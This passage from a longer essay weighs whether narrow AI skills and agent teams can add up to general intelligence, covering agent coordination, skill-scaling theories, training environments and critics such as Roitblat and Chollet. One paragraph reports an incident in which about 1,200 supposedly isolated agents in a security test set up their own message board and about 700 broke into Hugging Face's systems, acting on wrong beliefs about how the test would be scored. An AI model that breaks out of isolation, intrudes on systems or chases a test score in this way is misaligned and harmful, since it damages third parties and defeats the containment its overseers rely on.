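LeCun later helped make the argument at greater length. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) write that even if a brain is roughly a Turing machine, its limited memory, time and attention let it handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The arithmetic supports this claim. A rule that assigns yes or no to every combination of 50 yes-or-no facts needs a table with 2^50 entries, about 10^15, unless the rule has a pattern that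 allows a shorter description. To memorise one such rule without a pattern, a brain with 10^14 connections would have to store about eleven bits in each connection.

But no learner could do better with a rule that has no pattern, because the only option is to memorise the table. People's failure at such problems doesn't make them specialised in any interesting sense. Goldfeder and colleagues are more convincing about chess, which has patterns but which people still play badly compared with machines, despite centuries of study.

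Goldfeder and colleagues also draw a conclusion from limited resources that goes beyond the theorem. They argue that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among an infinite number of tasks, the amount for each task approaches zero. This assumes that every task needs a separate share, but learning to read, for example, takes effort once and then helps with thousands of tasks. They accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks have a common structure, and warn that it can do harm when the tasks compete for the network's limited capacity. Finding out how much structure real tasks share requires experiments, because a theorem about all possible problems cannot settle it.

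Much of this dispute is about the word "general". Both sides agree that people can't do everything but can learn an impressive range of things. Goldfeder and colleagues would drop the term AGI and aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills, an approach close to that of the AI researcher François Chollet.

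Their practical advice resembles Kurzweil's fourth premise. Although they deny that general intelligence exists, they recommend roughly the method by which he hoped to reach it. They want developers to build the best possible specialists and, where necessary, combine them into systems, with engineers designing how the specialists coordinate. They write that an AI that folds proteins shouldn't be the same one that folds laundry.

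### What an exponential of intelligence would measure

Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that a graph of intelligence growing exponentially needs intelligence on its vertical axis, and therefore a way to rank all minds. They think no such ranking exists. In their view, AI is a "strange intelligence" that combines superhuman abilities with failures hardly any person would make, and it may never pass through a stage where its abilities resemble a person's overall.

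Even if everyone agreed on how to rank systems by intelligence, the ranking wouldn't be enough to show exponential growth. Exponential growth involves repeated doubling, so it needs a scale on which "twice as much" has a meaning, as it does for length. On the ten-domain test, GPT-5's total is 2.1 times GPT-4's. The factor would be 2.5 if only mathematics counted, 1 if only memory retrieval counted, and infinite if only vision counted, because GPT-4 scored zero on vision. GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 on all these scales, but they imply very different rates of growth.

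The same progress can also be linear on one scale and exponential on another. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, has recently risen in a nearly straight line while METR's time horizon has kept doubling.

Chess has a similar ambiguity, although everyone agrees on what it means to win. Doubling a program's speed has typically added 50 to 70 points to its rating, so if speed doubles at regular intervals, the rating rises linearly. But the rating scale is logarithmic, and an extra 70 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about 1.5. The program's ability therefore grows linearly when measured in rating points but exponentially when measured in odds of winning.

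Exponential claims about AI make sense when they concern something with a natural unit, such as calculations per second per dollar, training compute, or the length of tasks that a model can complete. Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 only requires a machine to pass a particular test, so it doesn't need a scale of intelligence. But he bases his date for the Singularity on a billionfold expansion of human intelligence. His arithmetic shows a billionfold increase in calculations per second, and he gives no reason to think that intelligence would grow by the same factor.

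On the Legg–Hutter scale, a machine almost certainly couldn't be a billion times as intelligent as a person. The weights of all the environments add up to no more than 1, and so do the rewards within each environment, so no agent can score above 1. The person would therefore have to score less than a billionth. People probably score much higher than that, because they are good at the simple environments that carry the most weight.

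## How narrow abilities could combine into general ones

Any fixed collection of narrow programs, however large, leaves out almost every possible task. Anyone who expects narrow abilities to add up to general intelligence therefore has to explain how the result would handle tasks nobody prepared it for. People have proposed several mechanisms: dividing the work among separate systems, having a single network keep acquiring skills, combining a network's existing skills in new ways, and giving a model practice on so many kinds of task that it gets better at unfamiliar ones. Kurzweil's remarks about combining systems are closest to the first, though AI companies now use all of them.

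### Services that build new services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler treats AI systems as providers of services, such as translating a letter or designing a circuit. Developing an AI system also consists of tasks, including collecting data, training a network and testing it, and people can automate those too. Drexler calls the eventual result Comprehensive AI Services, a large collection of systems, some of which develop new services. When somebody wants a task done that no existing service can do, these systems build a new one for it.

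In his talk slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler writes that "automated service development is general intelligence". He distinguishes the ability to do a task from the ability to learn it. A translation service never has to learn circuit design, because that learning happens elsewhere in the collection of services.

This is a good answer to the complaint about a car with three separate bots. The bots would stay separate, but a passenger who wanted something new would get a fourth bot for that. The idea is also close to Kurzweil's claim that narrow AI research leads to strong AI without a second research programme, except that machines would do the research.

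Drexler's proposal needs development services that work on unfamiliar tasks. They have to find out what the customer wants, obtain suitable training data and recognise whether the new service works well. A critic could say that this just moves the general intelligence into the development services. The objection has some merit, but AI development is one field, and a system might master it while remaining poor at most other things.

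Speed is another difficulty. If a new service takes a week to build, the collection is general only for customers who can wait that long. A judge in Kapor's Turing test who taught the machine a new game would expect it to play within minutes. Companies can now often create new services almost instantly, in many cases by writing instructions for an existing language model. But this works because the model already has broad abilities, so it is weak evidence that narrow services can build each other.

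### A report divided among four agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that AGI may first appear as a network of AI agents, none of which has human-level general intelligence. An agent is a model that can take actions, such as searching the web or running code. Each agent would pass on work it does badly to one that does it better. The researchers call this patchwork AGI. They expect specialized agents to survive because the most capable model is too expensive for most jobs.

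In one example, four agents work together on a financial report. Agent A coordinates the work. Agent B searches for news and company filings, Agent C extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, and Agent D writes code to analyse the trend. Agent A then combines the results in a summary.

Suppose the company reported revenue of $4.2 billion for 2024 and $4.1 billion for 2025. In the 2025 filing, it corrected the 2024 figure to $3.9 billion because it had counted some sales too early. If Agent C takes each year's revenue from that year's filing, Agent D will calculate that revenue fell by 2.4 per cent, when it actually rose by 5.1 per cent. C processed the document containing the correction, but its job was to pass on two numbers, and A never saw the document.

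Agent A could prevent this by reading everything that C reads. But then A would need most of C's ability, and dividing the work would save much less.

Routing can fail before any of this happens if A doesn't recognise that it needs another agent. Suppose most of the year's profit came from selling an office building. The report should say so, and A may need an agent that understands accounting rules. But A has to recognise that the source of the profit matters before it can look for such an agent. Fodor raised the same problem about modules in the mind.

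Tomašev and colleagues emphasise other requirements, namely shared protocols for exchanging messages, a way for agents to find each other, and a low cost per transaction. Two such protocols, Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, already let C send a message to D, but C still has to decide what information D needs.

It could also be hard to tell when a patchwork had become an AGI, because there would be no single system to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest checking whether groups of agents regularly solve problems that no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. They would also count a network that hires people for narrow jobs as an AGI in a weaker sense, as long as the agents set the goals.

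### What happens when agents work in teams

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams that had the same tools and total computing budget. They tested 260 configurations, using nine models and six sets of tasks. In financial analysis, single agents succeeded 35 per cent of the time and teams with a coordinator 63 per cent. In a team, one agent could study regulation while another studied the company's filings and a third its operations.

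Teams did much worse than a single agent at making objects in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last. Success fell by 39 to 70 per cent, depending on how the researchers organised the team. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and made the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the first job took one step and every agent could already see the inventory. Messages between the agents used up computing that the team needed for the task.

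On average, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents. They tended not to help on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. If that pattern holds, teams will help less on any given task as models improve, though better models will also make harder tasks worth attempting.

The finance result supports a patchwork less strongly than it seems to, because every member of a team ran on the same model. It shows that dividing a job can help a fairly general model use its computing budget better, but not that systems with different narrow abilities can jointly do what none of them could do alone.

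*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) uses an economic model to describe the conditions under which narrow abilities combine into general ones. Each worker has a score for coding and one for writing. A team's competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores, 2/(1/coding + 1/writing), which is low if either average is low. A coder who scores 9 in coding and 1 in writing has a competence of 1.8, and so does a writer with the reverse scores. A team made up only of such coders also has a competence of 1.8, whatever its size. A team with equal numbers of these coders and writers averages 5 in both skills, so its competence is 5.

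Size brings costs too. In their example, output per worker is highest in a team of

m = 1.75/(1 − c) − 1 workers,

where c measures how well the members coordinate. At c = 0.75 the best size is 6, at 0.9 it is between 16 and 17, and at 0.97 it is about 57. As c approaches 1 the limit disappears. The formula is an illustration, which Imas and colleagues themselves call a little "ad hoc", but the trade-off it describes is plausible. Copies of one model should coordinate well because they can share their complete working state, but they all have the same weaknesses. Specialists can make up for each other's weaknesses but lose more in communication. A patchwork AGI would need specialists that coordinate almost as well as copies.

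Present-day agents are apparently far from this. Imas and colleagues cite research in which teams of language models failed on 41 to 87 per cent of benchmark tasks, and an estimate by the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown that coordination between agents accounts for less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs. They also describe an incident in July 2026, when about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in a security test created their own message board. About 700 of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, acting on shared false beliefs about how the test would be scored. So agents can organise themselves on a large scale without anyone designing it, but the beliefs they organise around can be wrong.

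Imas and colleagues cite a widely repeated finding by Kim and colleagues that agents working without coordination amplify errors up to 17.2 times. This figure deserves less weight because it estimates the extra work caused by failures between agents. The proportion of failed tasks was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high as for a single agent, and error amplification did not significantly predict performance once Kim and colleagues controlled for other factors.

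*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) lists repeated work, too little diversity and rising coordination costs as the usual explanations for why larger teams disappoint. The title refers to Fred Brooks's 1975 book about software projects, in which he observed that the number of pairs who may need to talk grows much faster than the team. Going from four agents to twenty, for example, raises the number of pairs from 6 to 190.

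Some researchers still think theory favours specialists. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare one large model with a router that sends each problem to the right specialist. In their analysis, the large model's error falls as N^(−1/D), where N is the number of training examples and D is roughly the number of quantities that can vary independently in a problem. For each specialist, a smaller number d replaces D. With D = 20, d = 4, ten specialists and 10^12 examples, the formulas give an error of about 0.25 for the single model and 0.01 for the specialists.

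The proof assumes that somebody has already divided the tasks perfectly and that the router rarely makes mistakes. Those were the difficult parts in the financial report. The proof also assumes that the single model doesn't learn the division by itself, although a large network can learn to process different kinds of input differently.

Chang (2026), in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, thinks language models already contain most of the necessary abilities and mainly lack coordination. He wants to add a layer that selects the relevant patterns, checks whether the reasoning supports the answer, remembers earlier commitments and decides when to stop. This is a useful list of what Agent A would have to do. His claim that training models to reason doesn't supply this layer seems too strong, since models that complete programming jobs lasting many hours have to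 check and revise their own work.

### Skills that accumulate in one network

Narrow abilities could also combine inside a single network, without agents passing messages to each other. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that a network learns many separate skills, which they call quanta. A skill might be recalling a fact, continuing a numbered list or adding two numbers. The network either has a skill or doesn't, and it learns the most useful ones first. A larger network trained on more data learns more skills.

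The model assumes that a few skills are needed very often and most are needed rarely. If k is a skill's position in the list, the fraction of predictions that need it is proportional to k^−(1+α), where α sets how quickly the frequencies fall. Suppose the network has learned the first n skills. Its remaining error comes from all the others:

(n+1)^−(1+α) + (n+2)^−(1+α) + … ≈ n^−α/α

The remaining error is therefore proportional to n^−α. If α is 0.5, learning a hundred times as many skills reduces the error by a factor of 100^0.5, or ten.

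This would explain how progress can be sudden on each task and smooth overall. A network that learns to add large numbers may improve abruptly at addition, but only a tiny part of the text involves addition. Thousands of such jumps, at different times, produce a smooth curve. On this view the scaling law is a sum of many narrow gains, which is almost exactly what the modular-intelligence hypothesis requires. Michaud and colleagues compare the skills they describe to the unintelligent agents in Minsky's *The Society of Mind*.

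The researchers first tested the idea on artificial data with 500 subtasks. Each input contained a subtask label and 100 binary digits. For each subtask, the network had to work out whether the number of 1s among three particular digits was odd or even. The researchers made some subtasks much more common than others, with α = 0.4. The network learned each subtask fairly suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, and the total error followed a smooth power law. So the mechanism works when the data consist of separate skills, but the researchers had built the data that way.

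The evidence from language is weaker. Michaud and colleagues tested the Pythia models, a family of language models that differ mainly in size, on about ten million tokens of text. The error dropped sharply at a particular model size on some tokens, but fell gradually on most. The researchers suggest that a typical token depends on many skills that each help a little. That could be true, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because it can explain sudden progress by one skill and gradual progress by several. The researchers acknowledge that a smooth process without separate skills might be the simpler explanation.

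They also looked for the skills inside the smallest Pythia model. For 10,000 tokens that it predicted well, they calculated how a small change to each connection would affect the prediction, and grouped tokens with similar results. Many groups had a recognizable pattern, including one of tokens that continue numerical sequences. If the theory is right, the sizes of the groups should follow the same power law as the frequencies of the skills. The theory predicted an exponent of −1.08, and they measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

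The prediction of −1.08 comes from a measured α of 0.083, which is close to earlier values from formulas without a floor. But the theory is about error above a floor, and the corrected Chinchilla formula, which includes a floor, has an exponent for model size of about 0.35. That would predict −1.35, which also fits the measurement. The choice of exponent greatly changes the share of predictions that would still need a missing skill, as the table shows.

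| Skills learned | α = 0.5 | α = 0.35 | α = 0.083 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.7% | 16% | 65% |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 44% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08% | 0.7% | 30% |

At α = 0.083, having a hundred times more skills removes only about a third of the remaining error, and cutting the error to a tenth would take about a trillion times more skills. Accumulating narrow skills looks like a practical route to broad ability if the frequencies fall quickly, but nearly hopeless if they fall slowly. We can't tell which is the case from the groups found in Pythia because they are too uncertain.

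Later research complicates the theory. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory accurately predicts how error falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast error falls during training. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), models gradually developed useful internal features before they suddenly mastered a task. A skill that appears suddenly in the results may therefore have developed gradually inside the network, perhaps from parts that other skills could share.

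The supply of data also sets a limit. Suppose a network needs the same number of examples to learn each skill. With α = 0.5, the skill at position 100n is 1,000 times rarer than the one at position n, so learning it takes 1,000 times as much text. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the theory to models that read the same text repeatedly, and points out that repetition doesn't create new rare skills.

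In its basic form, the theory treats skills as independent, so knowing a thousand of them doesn't make the next one easier to learn or allow the network to do anything new. A general network would then just be one that had learned a very large number of skills. If it could combine them, it would need far fewer.

### New combinations of old skills

Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal published a theory of such combinations in 2023. They assume that each piece of text draws on several skills chosen at random, and that a model's avoidable errors come from failing at one of them. If a task needs k skills and the model fails at each with a small probability e, it fails at the task with probability of about k × e. Halving a model's avoidable error should therefore let it handle pairs of skills as well as it handled single skills before, and cutting the error to a quarter should let it handle sets of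 four equally well.

Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, halving the avoidable error takes about 50 times as much training compute, so moving from single skills to sets of four, which requires two halvings, takes about 2,500 times as much. The number of possible tasks grows far faster, since 1,000 skills can form 499,500 pairs and about 4 × 10^10 sets of four. If the theory is right, a model becomes competent at tens of billions of combinations without learning them one by one. This is the best argument for expecting narrow skills to produce much broader abilities.

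The theory takes the scaling law as given and doesn't explain how a network combines skills. It also assumes that ordinary text mixes skills fairly randomly. If some skills almost never occur together, a low average error is weak evidence that a model can combine them.

A team led by Dingli Yu, including Arora and Goyal, tested the prediction with a test called Skill-Mix. They compiled about 100 language skills, such as using a metaphor or committing a particular logical fallacy, and about 100 topics. A program picks a topic and k skills at random, and the model has to write a few sentences on the topic that show all the skills. For example, it might have to write about sewing using a metaphor and a self-serving bias, such as a narrator blaming crooked seams on cheap thread. Language models graded the answers, and the researchers checked samples. They published only a tenth of the skills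 and topics so that developers couldn't train models for the test.

Most of the models they tested in 2023 began to struggle with two or three skills at a time, while GPT-4 still did reasonably well with five. The researchers argued that GPT-4 could not have seen most of these combinations during training.

The number of combinations doesn't establish this on its own, because a training set of ten trillion tokens contains about 10^11 passages of 100 tokens, more than the 4 × 10^10 sets of four skills. The rarity of each combination matters more. Suppose each skill appears in one passage in a hundred and each topic in one in a thousand, all independently. A given topic with four given skills would then appear about once in the whole training set, but with five skills it would appear only about 0.01 times, so success with five is much better evidence of composition than success with four. Common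 skills weaken the argument. If each skill appeared in one passage in ten, a given topic with five given skills would appear about a thousand times. For this reason, Yu and colleagues also scored the models with the most common skills excluded.

In a 2024 study, Haoyu Zhao and colleagues trained smaller models on texts that GPT-4 had written using one, two or three skills. The models then got better at combining four and five skills, although they had seen no examples with that many. This suggests that combining skills is partly a skill in itself, which a model can learn from easy cases and apply to harder ones.

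These results rule out the simplest version of the claim that language models only repeat what they have read. They are less direct evidence of general intelligence. The skills are mostly features of writing, and it is easier to put a metaphor next to a fallacy than to combine chemistry with contract law, where a mistake in one can ruin the other. The instructions also name every skill the model should use. In an unfamiliar problem, working out which skills are relevant often takes most of the effort, as it did for Agent A.

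### Practice in thousands of environments

In 2025 and 2026, AI companies put increasing effort into reinforcement learning on tasks made for training. Each task is part of an environment, which also includes the tools for doing the task and a way to score the result. For example, an environment might contain a copy of an online shop, with the task of changing a customer's delivery address without altering anything else. The model makes many attempts, a program checks the shop's database after each one, and training makes the successful actions more likely.

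Training models in environments can teach them rare skills that ordinary text doesn't. People write a great deal about spreadsheets, but they rarely record each click and its result. The Information, a technology publication, reported in September 2025 that Anthropic was considering spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. In December, the Chinese company DeepSeek said it had trained its V3.2 model in more than 1,800 environments with over 85,000 task instructions, many of which it had generated automatically.

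The companies might be developing general ability, or they might be training models on one profitable task after another. Dario Amodei defended the first view in his February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He compared reinforcement learning to the early history of language models, which generalised poorly when trained on narrow collections of text and much better when trained on a broad sample of the web. He expects reinforcement learning to generalise better too if the range of tasks is broad enough, and said the aim wasn't to teach the model every skill it would need.

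Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who worked on the correction to the Chinchilla formula, made a similar argument in 2025 with Matthew Barnett. They estimated that DeepSeek's earlier R1 model had practised on mathematics problems that would take a person about six years, and suggested that broad generalisation might need about 10,000 years' worth of varied tasks. The three had founded Mechanize, a company that sells environments, so they had a financial interest in this conclusion. The comparison with text is also uncertain, because web text was already plentiful and varied, but somebody has to build each environment, and builders naturally prefer tasks that a program can score.

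Patel objected in a December 2025 essay that the effort suggests poor generalisation. Companies don't train new employees on every piece of software they might use, because people learn most of it on the job. If models could soon learn that way, it would make little sense to pay for an environment that teaches them one web browser or spreadsheet. Ilya Sutskever made a related point by comparing two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world, and the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, but he thinks models are trained like the first.

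Patel's objection is good against the claim that models already learn as people do, but weaker as a prediction. A company can earn money this year from a model that handles spreadsheets, so it has a reason to buy the environment even if it expects a better learner in three years. And an experienced employee learns new software quickly partly because they have practiced with other software.

The two views make different predictions. If environments provide only coverage, a model will improve on the tasks it practised and on close variants, and the thousandth environment will take as much practice as the tenth. If they build generality, each new kind of task should take less practice than the last, and eventually some should take none. A rising average score doesn't show which view is right, because the score would rise under either one when the test resembles the training.

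Coverage alone could go much further if models could design good environments for whatever they were bad at. They would then provide something like Drexler's service for developing services, and the list of skills could grow without people choosing each entry. DeepSeek's automatically generated tasks are an early step in this direction. But someone still has to decide what is worth practising and what counts as success. Leading models failed to design useful tests for METR, which suggests that they can't yet make these decisions well.

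## The argument that narrow skills do not add up to general problem solving

Somebody has to choose the task, the tools and the scoring rule for every training environment. Some critics think this choice is the part of intelligence that narrow systems lack. Their argument goes like this:

1. A narrow system succeeds because people have given it a representation of its problem, meaning a description that fixes which facts matter, which steps are possible and what counts as success.
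2. General problem solving includes finding a representation when nobody has supplied one.
3. Making narrow systems larger, or adding more of them, never supplies this ability.

Therefore narrow systems don't become generally intelligent, however large or numerous they are.

If the argument is sound, engineers can't reach human-level AI by broadening and combining narrow programs, as Kurzweil expected, and cheaper computing won't help.

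### Roitblat's hedgehogs and the bridges of Königsberg

The data scientist Herbert Roitblat makes the argument at length in his book *Algorithms Are Not Enough* (2020). *AI Is No Match for the Quirks of Human Intelligence*, an article adapted from the book, distinguishes path problems from insight problems. A path problem, such as winning at chess, has a starting position, a goal and a set of permitted moves, and the solver can usually tell whether a move brings the goal closer. An insight problem has none of these. The solver has to find a new way of looking at it, and often can't tell whether they are making progress until the problem is nearly solved.

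One of his examples is a puzzle about Königsberg, a city that lay on both banks of a river and on two islands, all connected by seven bridges. The puzzle is whether anyone can walk through the city and cross each bridge exactly once. People who try one route after another keep getting stuck, but they can't be sure that no route works.

The solution is to count the bridges in each region instead of tracing routes. Walkers who enter a region by one bridge have to leave by another, so they use its bridges in pairs. A region can have an odd number of bridges only if the walk starts or ends there, so at most two regions can have an odd number. In Königsberg, one region had five bridges and the other three had three each. All four numbers are odd, so the walk is impossible.

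A program can get the same answer without this insight by checking every order in which to cross the seven bridges. There are 7! = 5,040 orders, which a computer can check in a fraction of a second. With 30 bridges there are about 2.7 × 10^32, and checking a billion of them every second would take about eight million billion years, while counting the bridges in each region would take only a minute or two. Search can replace insight in small problems, so Roitblat's distinction is less sharp than it looks. But even the search needs a representation, so somebody has to decide that only the regions and the bridges matter, and that the streets and the shape of the islands don't.

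Roitblat thinks machine learning depends on people in the same way. TechTalks' *Why AI can’t solve unknown problems* quotes his view that every machine-learning system has a representation, a way of measuring success and a way of updating itself. The system learns by searching for a path through the possible settings of its parameters. Its designers choose the space it searches, and Roitblat says nobody has a method for generating such spaces automatically.

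The Greek poet Archilochus wrote that the fox knows many things but the hedgehog knows one big thing. According to the summary of Roitblat's book, AI researchers have been building hedgehogs, and even a stack of hedgehogs can't match a fox's intelligence.

In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025), Roitblat calls AI's reliance on human work its "anthropogenic debt". He thinks much of this debt involves problems that no adjustment of parameters can solve. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that benchmark results hide much human tuning, guesswork about network design, and specialisation for each task. The thousands of environments that AI companies now use are good evidence that AI relies on human work, though not that it always will.

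### What Dreyfus, Mitchell and Larson add

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised a common way of reasoning from early successes as the first-step fallacy, a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. He returned to it in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012). The fallacy is to assume that AI research has been on a continuum towards true AI from the start, so that every improvement to a program counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

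A monkey at the top of a 30-metre tree has covered less than a ten-millionth of the distance to the moon. It has moved in the right direction, but climbing can't take it much further. The analogy is a good warning against extrapolating from results without asking how far the method can go, but it doesn't help anyone tell which methods have such a limit. Robert Goddard's first liquid-fuelled rocket, in 1926, was a step towards the moon even though it rose only about 12 metres, which is lower than many trees.

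Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, lists the belief that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence as the first of four fallacies. Her examples include Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and GPT-3, all of which people described as first steps towards something more general. She argues that the expert systems of the 1980s failed in new situations because the experts who supplied their rules also relied on common sense, which they used without noticing and so left out. Neural networks, she says, can fail because they learn shortcuts, statistical associations that give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. For example, a network might identify cows by the grass behind them.

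If Mitchell is right, a narrow system may contribute less to a general one than its score suggests. A network that identifies cows by recognising grass won't help a robot find a cow in a barn. Generality can come in degrees, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue, even if better results on one task don't increase it.

Erik Larson, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, argues in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that machines lack a type of inference called abduction, which is guessing the best explanation for something. Someone who knows that all shops close on public holidays, and that today is one, can deduce that a particular shop is closed. Someone who has found the shop closed on ten Mondays can infer by induction that it closes on Mondays. If it is closed on a Tuesday and an ambulance is outside, a passer-by may guess by abduction that the owner is ill. Larson thinks that older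 AI programs rely on deduction and machine learning on induction, and that nobody knows how to program abduction or get it by combining the other two.

Larson therefore gives a reason to expect that progress on narrow tasks will never produce general intelligence without a new idea. His claim has become harder to defend since 2021. Language models can now read an error message, suggest a cause and test it, which looks very much like abduction. Larson could reply that the model is only drawing on the many similar errors it has seen, but a mechanic guessing the cause of a strange noise also draws on experience with many engines.

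### Whether people supply the representation

The premise that people supply the representation is clearly true of Deep Blue, whose programmers defined chess positions and legal moves for it, but much less clearly true of neural networks. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The lists gave only the squares where players had put their discs, not the board, the colours or the rules. The network learned to predict legal moves, and the researchers could work out the state of almost every square from its internal activity. When they altered this internal representation of the board, the network's predictions changed to fit the new position.

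Researchers at first needed a fairly complicated decoder because they were looking for black and white discs. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a very simple decoder worked if they looked for the discs of the player about to move and those of the opponent, a way of describing the board that nobody had given the network.

Roitblat denies that deep networks learn their own representations. He argues, according to TechTalks, that a network's structure determines which representations it can derive. But the network can still learn which of those representations to use. The brain's structure also limits people, who are good at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, worse in three and nearly helpless in four. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that every learner needs built-in assumptions, so having them can't be what makes a network narrow.

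Roitblat's argument about goals is stronger. Li and colleagues chose the game, described it as a list of squares and defined success as predicting a legal move. The network learned a representation within a problem they had set.

Language models weaken this point without removing it. A user can describe a problem in ordinary words, and the model has to select a representation, such as an equation, a program or a table. The designers supplied the text format but didn't prepare the particular problem. The user's wording still affects how well the model does. *Same Task, Different Statement* (2026) gave eight models problems in mathematics, logic and programming and restated them without changing the task. The researchers used 1,064 problems to learn which kinds of restatement helped, then applied a simple selection rule to another 1,064. The models gained 11 per cent on the problems selected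 for rewriting.

The models evidently didn't always find the most helpful description by themselves, but a simple rule could partly make up for this. People have the same weakness. Roitblat describes an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When a treatment was described as saving 200 lives, 72 per cent of participants preferred it to a gamble. When it was described as resulting in 400 deaths, which is the same outcome, only 22 per cent did.

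Reasoning models sometimes write "let's re-evaluate" mid-answer and change direction, which looks like a moment of insight. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a correct answer after such a change may come from general competence or memorised material instead of the change itself. The researchers tested models on cryptic crosswords, mathematics and sliding-block puzzles. Making the models reconsider when uncertain raised their accuracy, so the models had not always reconsidered when they should have.

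Insight matters in ordinary work as well as in riddles. *The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (2025) argues that debugging a program and revising a scientific hypothesis involve similar changes of representation. Debugging is now one of the tasks language models do best, and long programming jobs depend on it. So the premise holds for the systems Kurzweil described in 1991, but only partly for today's language models.

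### How much of expertise is stored patterns

General problem solving may also require less insight than Roitblat suggests, because human experts rely heavily on patterns they already know. In the 1970s William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master recognised familiar groups of pieces in positions from real games and so remembered far more pieces than a beginner, but hardly any more when the pieces stood at random.

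Roitblat himself gives another example, a man known as SF who after long practice could repeat up to 81 random digits. Most people can repeat about seven. SF was a keen runner, and he grouped the digits into race times, dates and other familiar facts. When the researchers switched to consonants, he could repeat only about six. His stored patterns gave him a remarkable but very narrow skill, much like a chess program's. But he had also thought of using race times himself, which is the kind of step Roitblat considers essential.

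Insights can also become stored patterns. In *Leveraging Speech to Identify Signatures of Insight and Transfer in Problem Solving* (2026), people thought aloud while they corrected false equations by moving one matchstick. After their first success, those who kept getting the same type of problem named the type more and more often. They had apparently turned a discovery into a category they could reuse. A person who has done this many times can solve many new problems by recognising their type.

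People also often fail at insight problems. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two strings that hung from a ceiling, too far apart to reach at once. The solution is to tie a tool to one string, set it swinging, and catch it while holding the other. Fewer than half found it without a hint. If so many adults fail, a machine doesn't have to solve such problems reliably to match human intelligence. The premise requires only that a general problem solver sometimes finds its own representation, and SF's race times support that well.

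### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

A high score on a task doesn't show whether a system can work out for itself how to approach a new problem. Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that developers can instead produce skill with built-in knowledge or training data. OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, beat leading players after 45,000 years' worth of practice. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its release non-champion players had found ways to beat it reliably.

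Playing chess well is good evidence of intelligence in people, because a strong player must have learned the game and could presumably have learned many other things instead. We can't infer the same about a program, because its developers may have done the work that required general intelligence.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. In simplified form, each task contributes

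value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and a system's intelligence is the average over a chosen set of tasks. The terms are:

- **Value** is how much the people doing the measuring care about the task.
- **Skill** is the average score of the program that the system produces after training.
- **Generalisation difficulty** runs from 0 to 1. It is the share of the shortest good solution that is still missing after someone has taken everything useful from the initial system and from the shortest program that does perfectly in training.
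- **Priors** are the share of the solution that the system contains before training.
- **Experience** is the relevant information, new to the system, that it receives during training, relative to the length of the solution. It can exceed 1, because a slow learner has to receive the same information repeatedly.

Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. In training, a program learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero". The next point, −0.1, is "true", so the rule fails. A program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. A solution that works in training may therefore lack something a later situation requires.

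He also compares a learner that needs ten steps of training with one that needs a hundred. For example, suppose both reach a skill of 0.9 on a task with a value of 1, and each step offers 8 per cent of the solution. The table adds a program whose developers built in the whole solution.

| System | Skill | Generalisation difficulty | Priors | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner, 10 steps | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.45 |
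| Slow learner, 100 steps | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 8 | 0.05 |
| Finished program | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All three would get the same score on an ordinary benchmark, but the fast learner is about eight times as intelligent as the slow one by Chollet's measure. The finished program gets zero because nothing is left for it to generalise. A collection of finished programs would also get zero on every task it covers, no matter how many programs it contained.

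This supports the critics, but largely because of how Chollet defines intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that efficiency covers everything people mean by the word. Chollet himself accepts that skill is the right measure if the skill is all anyone wants. Kapor's Turing test, for example, ignores how quickly a system learns and how large its training budget was. Efficiency matters when nobody can foresee the situations a system will face, because then nobody can prepare it for them.

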